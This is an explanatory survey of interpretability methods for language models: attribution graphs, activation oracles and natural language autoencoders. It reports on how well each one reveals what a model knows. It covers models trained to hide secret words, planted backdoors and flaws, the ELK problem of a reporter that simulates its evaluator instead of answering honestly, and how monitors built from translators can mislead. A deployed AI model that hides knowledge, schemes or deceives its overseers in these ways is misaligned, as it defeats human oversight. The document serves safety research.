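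The graph described the stand-in, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it on Claude, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but left the general group for capitals largely unaffected, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the general group instead, Claude completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

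The researchers then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, although places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

The prompt still mentioned Dallas and did not mention California. If Claude had relied only on a memorised sentence about Dallas, the swap should not have produced California's capital. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the result.

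Šekrst and Geld use the same case to show that a reconstruction score doesn't measure how well a description explains the model's answer. The intermediate activation could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both mean Texas, so a reconstructor that recovered only Texas would give them equal scores, but only the first explains how Texas comes into the answer. A real activation contains much more than Texas, so the two phrases would not score exactly the same in practice, but any difference would depend on how close the reconstructed vectors were to the original, not on which phrase explained more.

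Checks like this take a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues say that a practised person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, and that validation takes longer. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. A tool that writes a paragraph about any activation on request is attractive by comparison.

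### What understanding a model could mean

People who want to understand a model may want different things. A perfect NLA would reconstruct every activation exactly and write nothing false about what an activation contains. That would be enough for some purposes, such as an auditor checking only whether Claude has registered that a scenario is staged, because the auditor's question is about the activation's content.

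The translation would not necessarily reveal what the activation causes. An activation's effects depend on the layers that process it next, so the same activation could lead to a different answer in a model with different later layers. In the Spanish experiment described earlier, Claude's representation of "Spanish" determined which author it named but not the language it continued the passage in. A verbalizer might learn which outputs tend to follow which activations, but its descriptions would then combine what is in the activation with information about the rest of the network.

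Researchers would also still not know which algorithm produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs read out what an activation encodes at one point, and cannot show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements. For example, a model might get 28 from "4 * 7" by retrieving a stored product or by adding 7 four times, and the activation that encodes 28 may carry no trace of the method. Even if researchers translated every layer, they would still have to infer what happened between them.

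Predicting behaviour in new situations is harder still. An NLA needs an activation, so you have to run the model on the new input first, and by then you can read its answer. In the earlier example of a model with a crude rule about crawling animals, a description of the model's state during the spider question could be true without mentioning the rule, and a reader who didn't know the rule couldn't predict the model's mistake about ants.

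An NLA may be least useful to someone who wants assurance that nothing dangerous has been missed. Each description covers a single activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. They also say that some information might be impossible to put into words. A model with a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) may be unable to describe the trigger, even though mechanistic tools can detect it. Translations also cover only the prompts that people have tried.

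Mechanistic methods do not currently provide this assurance either. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem in a model with their own methods would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed one.

### Trusting a tool that nobody understands

People can trust a tool they don't understand if they can check its results. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is also a large neural network. Biologists trust it because they have compared its predictions with structures measured in the laboratory, not because they can follow its calculations. People could come to trust a translator in the same way, if other methods repeatedly confirmed its claims.

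Users of a transparent tool, however, can still misinterpret its results, as the conflicting labels for one direction in BERT showed. And some statements from an opaque tool are easy to test. If a verbalizer wrote that Claude had worked out that the state was Texas, researchers could check this by swapping in California, as they did with the attribution graph. A claim needs to make a prediction that could turn out false, and whether it does depends more on the claim than on the tool that suggested it.

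Translators may also be useful without being reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend them mainly as a source of hypotheses for researchers to check by slower methods. They also advise reading descriptions for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements. For example, the repeated mentions of Russian led them to faulty training data. A good hypothesis can save weeks of searching, and researchers lose only the time spent checking if it turns out to be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues, who work with mechanistic methods, expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, particularly as models become more capable.

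Defenders of translators can add that mechanistic methods also depend on substitutes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Dallas graph in *Circuit Tracing*. When they replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the stand-in agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones, where the original was more than 80% confident. For an individual prompt, they can add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they note that the stand-in may still use different mechanisms. When they altered individual features, the original model's responses mostly agreed with the graphs.

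*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests the method on a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out. They had studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The transcoder's features had sensible labels related to large numbers, but one of the most influential promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, and could promote 62 even after 90. The features were readable, but they did not divide up the computation as the known neurons did.

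This criticism of the graph is fair, but it weakens the swap experiment less. Šekrst and Geld concede that the Texas and California features belong to the stand-in, but still regard the Dallas experiment as the best standard available because "Sacramento" came from Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues likewise rely most on changes in the model's actual output. Some of the effects they measure on other features follow automatically from how they set up the intervention, so those effects confirm little.

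Together these replies make a strong case for using translators, but they do not refute the argument's conclusion, because in each one the reason to believe a translation comes from outside its text: a record of confirmed claims, a successful swap, or a search through training data.

That kind of evidence is rarest when the stakes are high. Laboratories can measure the shape of a protein, but nobody has an independent record of a commercial model's secret goals. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to treat translations as hypotheses works best for the claims that need it least. Researchers can check claims about ordinary behaviour by steering the model or inspecting its training data. For hidden goals and strategic deception, they know the right answers only in model organisms, where they planted the flaws themselves. A translator that detects planted flaws might still miss one that nobody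 planted. Šekrst and Geld extend the objection to Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness.

The proposed remedy is to set conditions that translations must meet before anyone relies on them. Researchers would test a sample of explanatory claims by changing the model's state and observing its behaviour. They would report statements that identify a state separately from statements that explain it, and mark untested explanations as hypotheses. They would also report the rate of false statements about the input text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's processing. Auditors would record an explanation only after it had passed an experimental test.

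This would help, though it cannot create a ground truth where none exists. Researchers can often test part of a larger claim. For example, nobody can directly confirm that a model is scheming against its developers, but that claim might imply that the model keeps track of which of its actions they can observe. Researchers can vary what the developers can observe and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Even if it does, the model may not be scheming, since an honest model might also keep track of this.

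### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem of checking reports about things people cannot see for themselves predates activation translators. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The owners approve plans whose predicted footage looks good.

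Some plans are too complicated for the owners to follow. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. The predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They don't formally define knowledge, but one of their informal criteria is that some feature of the system's computation reliably corresponds to the fact and helps the system perform well.

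The obvious solution is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owners can train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. But at least two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly.

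One is the direct translator. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and answers "No" if it finds the diamond in a robber's bag. The other is the human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe, and answers "Yes". On the training questions, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

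An activation oracle is in much the same position as this reporter. It receives a model's internal state and learns from questions that people, or other language models, could answer. Good answers to such questions do not show whether it has learned to read the activation or to give the answer that a well-informed reader of the prompt would expect.

NLAs have an advantage here because no person grades their answers. If an activation contains information about tampering that the footage does not show, a description of only what a viewer would believe leaves part of the activation unexplained, so training rewards the verbalizer for adding the missing fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest on similar grounds that a verbalizer may report honestly even when the target model would not. But the verbalizer may still leave out a fact that barely changes the vector, or express it in a code that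 people can't read. The warm start also weakens the advantage, because its example descriptions were another model's guesses.

A reporter's answers can depend on the internal state without being translations of it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for this dependence, and gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the state as a random seed, a source of arbitrary numbers, to pick one of the many situations that would fit the footage. Its answers could be vivid and specific, and would change whenever the state changed, even though it had picked the situation arbitrarily. So if a translation varies with the activation, that is weak evidence that its details are right.

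Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this worry into a theorem. In their definition, an answer y to a question about some fact Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations)

where the probabilities come from the system's own model of the world. An honest answer is therefore the system's best guess, even if the guess is wrong. They contrast an honest system with one that gives whatever answer its evaluator would consider true. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Any training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may then produce the one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system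 will simulate the evaluator.

The theorem shows that even a perfect evaluator does not guarantee honesty, but it does not show how likely dishonesty is. The proofs also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so they do not cover cases where a model has concepts that people lack. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability to provide better feedback during training. That feedback would have to come from a method with some independent support, because a translator trained only on graded answers would raise the same doubt about honesty.

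Solving the problem would not require a full understanding of the model. Christiano and colleagues point out that the vault's owners would not need to know how the tampering worked. A truthful "No" would be enough for them to reject the plan. For some safety purposes, then, a translator that was reliable about a few plain facts would suffice, even if no one understood the model's algorithms.

### Reading the neurons directly

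Translators appeal to researchers partly because a network's own neurons looked unreadable. Many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. On this view, researchers need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

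In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was a misreading. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature in an image model appeared to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says no later part of the network reads that combination, so nothing was hidden there. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture.

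The essay gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's range, called poles, separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

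Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that first detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the things it detects are unrelated.

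If this is right, researchers could study the network's own parts, without a stand-in and without a translator that is as obscure as the model. That would remove one of the main reasons for accepting an opaque tool. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker activations are included. Counting only strong activations raises the share of neurons whose jobs belong together to about 97%, but the samples are relatively small.

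Legible neurons might not rule out superposition, either. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas. Polysemanticity is an observation about individual neurons, whereas superposition concerns how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A model could have legible neurons in its MLP blocks and still represent many overlapping concepts in the vectors that pass between layers, which are the vectors activation translators read.

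A neuron's label can also describe what activates the neuron without explaining what the neuron does. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to the Titanic and appeared to have unrelated functions as well. The labelling tool used only the text before each activation, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Ameisen and colleagues worked with readable features, but their graph for a single prompt often contained hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after they removed the less important parts.

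## Does the translation say more than the model's input already does?

A researcher who translates an activation already has the prompt that produced it. If the translation contains only what a careful reader could infer from that prompt, it may be accurate, but the researcher learns nothing about the model from it. The researcher learns about the model only if the translation contains privileged information, meaning information available from the model's internals but not from its input and output.

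*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a question about someone called Alice. The target model reads a prompt that mentions her, and a researcher asks the translator which country she comes from. If the target recalled the country while reading, the translator may find it in the activation. But the translator could also recover input text, such as the name "Alice", from the activation and answer from its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer is the same either way, because the translator usually starts as a copy of the target and knows the same facts. In the spider example, a translator that recovers "the animal that spins webs" can write "spider" whether or not the target had identified the animal.

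### Giving a model only the text

Li and colleagues began with questions that the developers of earlier translators had used to show that their methods worked. The questions cover six kinds of fact: a country's currency and food, an athlete's sport and position, the company behind a product, and the constellation a star belongs to. The researchers tested Patchscopes, which patches an activation into another prompt and needs no training, and a translator trained on the LatentQA questions. Llama 3.1 8B was both target and translator in one set of tests, and Ministral 8B was both in another. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

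They also gave a copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. If the questions required privileged information, this copy should have done worse than the translators. With Llama, it got 64% right on average, the same as the trained translator. Patchscopes got 38%, even though it had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer that could receive the activation, and counted as right if any of them was correct. With Ministral, the text-only copy got 68%, the trained translator 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

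Results on some tasks differed from the average. With Llama, the trained translator did significantly better than the text-only copy on athletes' positions (66% against 59%) and sports (84% against 76%). It may have found some privileged information, but the scoring could also explain the gap, because LatentQA training teaches a translator to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer.

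The translators may still have used the activations. The text-only copy has the same parameters as the target, so it can compute similar activations as it reads. The problem is that the questions cannot distinguish a translator that reads facts the target has recalled from one that reads only the prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that such tests can detect whether a model has lost information about its input during processing, but not whether it has added any. High scores on these tests are therefore not evidence of privileged information.

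In principle, a translator built from a different model would make it easier to tell which model's knowledge an answer came from. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, but the resulting translator was too inaccurate to settle the question. It scored 0% on currencies, compared with 79% for the Llama translator, and only 20% in its best category.

### Reconstructing the prompt

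Unlike the text-only copy, a translator never receives the prompt, so it can rely on text inversion only if the activations preserve enough of the wording. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct each passage from its layer 15 activations. They ran this inverter on activations from the fact questions, a kind of text it had not seen in training. They then gave its reconstruction, including any errors, to an ordinary copy of Llama along with the question.

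When the inverter received the activations for every token, the copy again averaged 64%. It differed significantly from the trained translator in three categories, doing better on food (59% against 45%) and worse on athletes' positions (58% against 66%) and sports (76% against 84%).

A single activation preserved much less. With the better of two inverters, the copy matched or beat Patchscopes in three categories but scored well below it in the others, including athletes' sports (49% against 73%) and stars (5% against 28%). Patchscopes again benefited from its many attempts. When the researchers restricted it to one source layer and one destination layer, its scores fell to between 6% and 16%, and the copy did better in every category except stars.

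The experiment shows that activations preserve enough of the prompt for text inversion to score about as well as the trained translator. Nobody examined how the translator produced its answers, so it may work differently.

### Teaching the target about invented people

To find out whether a translator's answers draw on what the target learned or what the translator learned, researchers need to train the two on different facts. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of biographies and interviews of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They trained the target models, but not the translator, on this dataset. They then gave the target a prompt that mentioned a person but none of the facts, and asked the translator about that person.

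A translator might still guess some answers from the name, so the researchers made three versions of the dataset. In the first, the attributes fit stereotypes about each name. Karvonen and colleagues, who later rebuilt the dataset, give the example of Ahmed Hassan, an Egyptian who likes koshari and backgammon. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, so Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and drink sangria. In the third, they invented the attributes as well as the people. The table gives the accuracy of the LatentQA-trained translator with a Llama target.

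| Question | Attributes fit the name | Attributes shuffled | Attributes invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Music | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |

The translator was apparently guessing from people's names rather than reading their biographies from the target's activations. Running only the stereotyped version might have hidden this, because names there hinted at the answers. Even a text-only model that had never encountered these people got 36% of their countries right, and the translator's accuracy fell sharply once names no longer gave such hints. Li and colleagues also found that the translator's answers for the shuffled target matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled attributes, which were the only ones the target had learned.

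Patchscopes still got 24% of the shuffled sports and 27% of the board games right. Li and colleagues suspect these were lucky guesses, because there are few common sports and games and the method had many attempts.

The zeros for invented attributes are less informative than they look. The researchers confirmed that the target had learned these facts, but the translator could have reported them only by producing names of foods and countries it had never seen. The shuffled version is a fairer test because all the answers are familiar words.

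### When only the translator knows the answer

Li and colleagues next expanded the invented world's dataset to 200 people, with at most ten possible answers to each question, and trained the translator on it too, before the usual LatentQA training. The translator's accuracy then ranged from 15% to 33%, depending on the question. The added training may have supplied the vocabulary it needed to decode the target's knowledge, or the translator may have been answering from its own knowledge of the invented world.

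To distinguish these explanations, the researchers applied the translator to an ordinary Llama model that had never learned about the invented people. A translator that reported only information in the target should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%. It averaged 27% over the six questions, compared with 24% when the target had learned the facts. Patchscopes averaged 37% on the ordinary model and 35% on the one that had learned the facts. Some correct answers were probably chance, since there were so few possible answers. But whether they came from chance or from information in the translators, the target's training made no visible difference to the scores. An auditor using such a translator could wrongly conclude that a model had learned something dangerous, when the information was only in the translator.

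The target's activations seem to have contained at least some of the facts. Li and colleagues checked this because no method could have found facts that were not there. They trained a linear probe on activations for 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. It scored between 18% and 38%, about as well as the trained translator. A probe has no general knowledge to fall back on, so its correct answers probably came from the activations.

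However, the researchers ran this comparison only where the translator had also learned the facts, because the earlier versions of PersonaQA had too few people to train a probe properly. The low scores on the shuffled version could therefore mean either that the translator failed to read the facts or that the activations contained little information about them.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their models were small, with about 8 billion parameters, and that they relied mainly on question answering, although they found the same trends on other tasks. Their trained translator was trained only on LatentQA, a narrower range of data than later activation oracles were trained on. They still consider translators promising, but want tests that control for the source of an answer. For example, researchers could find inputs that the target and the translator would answer differently, then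 check whether the translator's answer matches the target's.

### Secrets trained into the target

Karvonen and colleagues addressed this challenge by testing their activation oracles on models that had acquired a secret or a new behaviour through extra training, using prompts that mostly did not reveal it. The oracles were trained only on activations from the models before this extra training, so they could not have memorised the secrets.

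In a task called Taboo, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the training data. The researchers recorded each model's activations as it declined a request to reveal the word, then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

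The oracle also did better at identifying hidden instructions given to Llama 3.3 70B, scoring 59% against 52%. This is weaker evidence of privileged information because the prompt contained the instruction in base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. Karvonen and colleagues say that nobody could recover any of the secrets from the prompt alone, but a translator that recovered the encoded string might have been able to decode it.

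The test of biographical facts used a shuffled PersonaQA with 100 people and prompts such as "My name is Maria Silva". Oracles for three open models averaged about 14% accuracy, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although it did no better with the full training mixture than with less varied data. Guessing would usually fail because a given answer often applied to only three to five of the people, and the shuffling had removed stereotypes as a clue. The oracles must therefore have got some of these facts from the target's activations.

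Even so, prompting could reveal the same facts. The target models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked open questions about a person, so by the strict definition this information was not privileged, even though it was absent from the prompt. The secrets are a better test because the models would not state them when asked. On those, the oracle beat the best prompting methods in two of three tasks. In the third, it did no better than a prompting trick such as having the model continue a message that begins "The secret is".

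The target models' knowledge was also fragile. When the researchers rephrased the biographical questions as yes-or-no questions, the models' accuracy dropped to about 55%, close to chance. Some oracles did better on these questions than the models did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations might not represent the facts robustly, which would limit what any oracle could read from them.

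Their evidence on bad tendencies is weaker. They trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. They subtracted the original model's activations from each altered model's on an unrelated prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent then used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the extra training had been about. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an existing method.

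A score of 2 means that the agent identified roughly the right topic, such as medicine, but not that the advice was bad. Higher scores may not have been possible, because only one of the six models behaved badly much outside its topic. But the experiment shows only that the oracle could help identify the subject of harmful training, not that it could detect the harm.

The Taboo and shuffled-biography experiments rule out the strongest form of the worry, that a translator can only repeat the prompt and add its own knowledge. But individual answers are still not trustworthy, because the oracle got most secret words and most biographical facts wrong. Its accuracy also depended on which tokens the activations came from, and researchers can pick the best tokens only if they already know the secret, which an auditor is still trying to discover.

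When a model isn't hiding anything, asking it directly may also work as well as translating its activations. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her* and found three errors among fourteen details. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well, and the researchers did not pursue this use of the oracle further.

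### A benchmark that tries to rule out text inversion

Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a set of eleven tests for activation oracles, alongside their improved oracles in June 2026. Several tests cover questions that the preceding text may not settle, such as whether the target is about to abandon its current line of reasoning, or which answer it would give if interrupted and forced to answer immediately. The benchmark also includes a version of Taboo.

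Another test, called "Not Just Reading Tokens", compares activations from identical tokens in different contexts. Suppose the words "She gave him the rest" follow a story about apples in one prompt and a story about money in another. An oracle that recovers only those five words will give the same answer both times, so the test checks whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. Bauer and colleagues call this a relatively clean test, and their new oracles did considerably better on it. But attention carries earlier text forward, so the activations at "the rest" may encode the word "apples". An oracle that reads only the nearest tokens would fail the test, but one that recovers earlier words from the prompt could still pass.

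The new training nearly doubled the overall score and raised the score for giving specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and consider the oracles' greater ease of use more important. The oracles they trained for particular tasks could usually match a linear probe but never clearly beat one.

How an oracle compares with a reader of the text depends on how many activations the oracle receives. In one test, the original oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. It averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last fifty. An ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text scored about the same as the oracle with twenty activations and slightly lower than the oracle with fifty. Both scored poorly, though, and Bauer and colleagues warn that language models are unreliable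 judges of open-ended answers like these.

The most direct check on text inversion appears in a footnote. Early in the project, the researchers trained a model on the same task as an oracle, but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of the activations. It performed similarly to the oracle. The researchers were not confident enough in this result to present it as strong evidence, so it needs a proper replication. If it held for every task, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose text people can already read. They could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information and help audit a model that differs from the oracle.

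Taboo provides better evidence for the oracles. Given a single activation, an oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues also sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. The oracle was right in 94.3% of these, though they made up only 19.4% of all cases. The prompt did not contain the secret word, so an oracle that only reconstructed the prompt should not have been able to name it.

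### Benchmarks for natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated their NLAs on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. One task was to identify user traits, such as occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. Scores on these tasks improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

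A model with the full input would probably also do well on these tasks, so the researchers use them only to compare NLAs with one another, especially at different stages of training. The rising scores are evidence that the descriptions become more informative, but much of that information could still come from the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer's own reasoning may interfere less because it receives one activation instead of the whole conversation. This gives it less material from which to draw conclusions that the target did not. They contrast this with asking the target a follow-up question, such as whether a conversation was part of a test, because the target could then reread the conversation and find clues it had missed. Experiments by Li and colleagues lend this some support, since a single activation yielded much poorer reconstructions of the prompt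 than a full set. But a verbalizer with little information can still fill the gaps with guesses, as Chalnev's did when it turned Alice and her apples into Sarah and her marbles.

The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the target, so it begins with the same knowledge. This avoids the failures that Li and colleagues saw when the two models had different knowledge, but it makes it harder to tell which model a fact came from. For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model with a planted flaw, they built the verbalizer from the flawed model. They acknowledge that its parameters contained implicit knowledge of the documents used to plant the flaw. A faint hint in the activation might have been enough for the verbalizer to fill in the rest from its own parameters.

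### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for those that would seem to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs similar checks, in which researchers apply a method to a system that cannot contain what they are looking for.

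For a neural network, the simplest check is to replace the trained parameters with random ones and repeat the whole analysis. Suppose the method gets some score on the trained network, and the researchers also run it on B randomised copies. The chance of seeing such a good score if training had contributed nothing is estimated as

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

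If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If two match it, p rises to 3/21, or about 0.14, and the result is no longer convincing.

The paper applies this test to linear probes. Probes trained on BERT's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes trained on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depend on which words are in the review. The probes were doing something close to text inversion, and words like "awful" may be all they needed.

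Other probes did pass the test. They predicted the locations of places from the vectors for their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Before any layer had processed them, these vectors already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model's own processing had contributed something. The relevant measure is this improvement over the random network, not over guessing.

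The experiments did not include activation translators, and a randomised target might be too easy a test for them. A translator that has only received activations from trained networks may write nonsense when given activations from a randomised one. It would then score poorly because the input was unfamiliar, and we would learn little about where its usual answers come from. The paper also suggests milder changes, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained version.

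Researchers can also leave the target as it is and pair questions with the wrong activations, for example by asking about one prompt while supplying activations from another. The paper lists a general form of this control, permuting the inputs. If the answers are just as good, they did not depend on the right activations. Bauer and colleagues used a similar swap in further training, as one part of a reward meant to encourage oracles to change their answers when the context changed. The training improved some scores and worsened others.

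Neither control fully separates what the target has learned from the text of the prompt, because mismatching the activations also removes the information they carry about that text. To separate them, it is better to keep the prompt the same and change only what the target has learned. Li and colleagues did this when they applied their translator to a Llama model that had never learned about the invented people. In Taboo, researchers could give the same prompt to the original Gemma, which has no secret word, and count how often the oracle still answers "moon".

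## Does rebuilding the activation from the text show that the text is true?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can be checked by how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's description, a built-in check that activation oracles lack. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes reconstruction as the main criterion that NLA users apply. A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) shows that the descriptions carry information about the activations, but false descriptions can carry information too. If someone always says "Tuesday" to mean Thursday, you can understand them once you know the habit. Similarly, the reconstructor can learn during training which activations the verbalizer's false statements correspond to.

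### What the reward leaves out

Training does not directly reward truth. If the reconstructor turns "eight legs" and "six legs" into the same vector, both get the same reconstruction reward, whichever number is correct.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves a more general version of this point. Take a trained pair and a rule σ that exchanges texts one for one, for example by swapping "spider" and "teapot" wherever they occur. The verbalizer now applies the rule to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes the rule before it reads. With AV for the verbalizer, AR for the reconstructor and ∘ for "applied after", the new pair computes

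(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The rule and its inverse cancel out, so every activation gets the same reconstruction as before and every score based on reconstruction stays the same. But the text a person reads is now about teapots. So no FVE, however high, guarantees that a reader will learn the truth.

The proof does not show that training produces such pairs. According to the paper, reconstruction and truth may still be correlated among the NLAs people actually train. The penalty for drifting away from the warm start also makes a wholesale swap unlikely, if the warm start used words in their ordinary sense.

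Some true information earns no reward either, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* shows with a short calculation. Training rescales activations and predictions to length 1, so the squared distance between an activation h and a prediction u is 2 − 2h·u, where h·u is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Many activations could lead to the same description. If μ is the average of those activations, the best prediction points in the direction of μ, and the lowest average loss the reconstructor can reach is

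2 − 2‖μ‖

The loss depends only on the average of the activations compatible with the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a verbalizer correctly describes the activation as horizontal. That rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two average to (0, 0), so the loss is 2, the same as with no description. Real activations will rarely cancel this neatly, but the example shows that a verbalizer can produce a true and informative description without reducing the loss.

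### An NLA trained on falsehoods

If reconstruction favoured true descriptions, training should correct an NLA that starts with false ones. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's released code. They trained one NLA normally and gave another a warm start on false descriptions. To produce these, they told Claude to work out which features of a passage a model would use, then write something related to those features but completely false.

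One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, Latin American textile pictures, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude got the final word right, but wrongly claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, that the advertisement had already listed four materials, and that "wheat" closed an aside about Japanese pottery.

After training, the researchers collected descriptions of 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and judged whether each claim was true of the input text, giving partial credit for partly true claims.

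| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Claims true of the text after warm start | Claims true of the text after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost matched the normal NLA in reconstruction, though almost nothing in its text was true. As the normal NLA got better at reconstruction, it lost nearly two thirds of its true claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites the experiment as a real case of what its proof allows in principle, though the two NLAs are not exact relabellings of each other.

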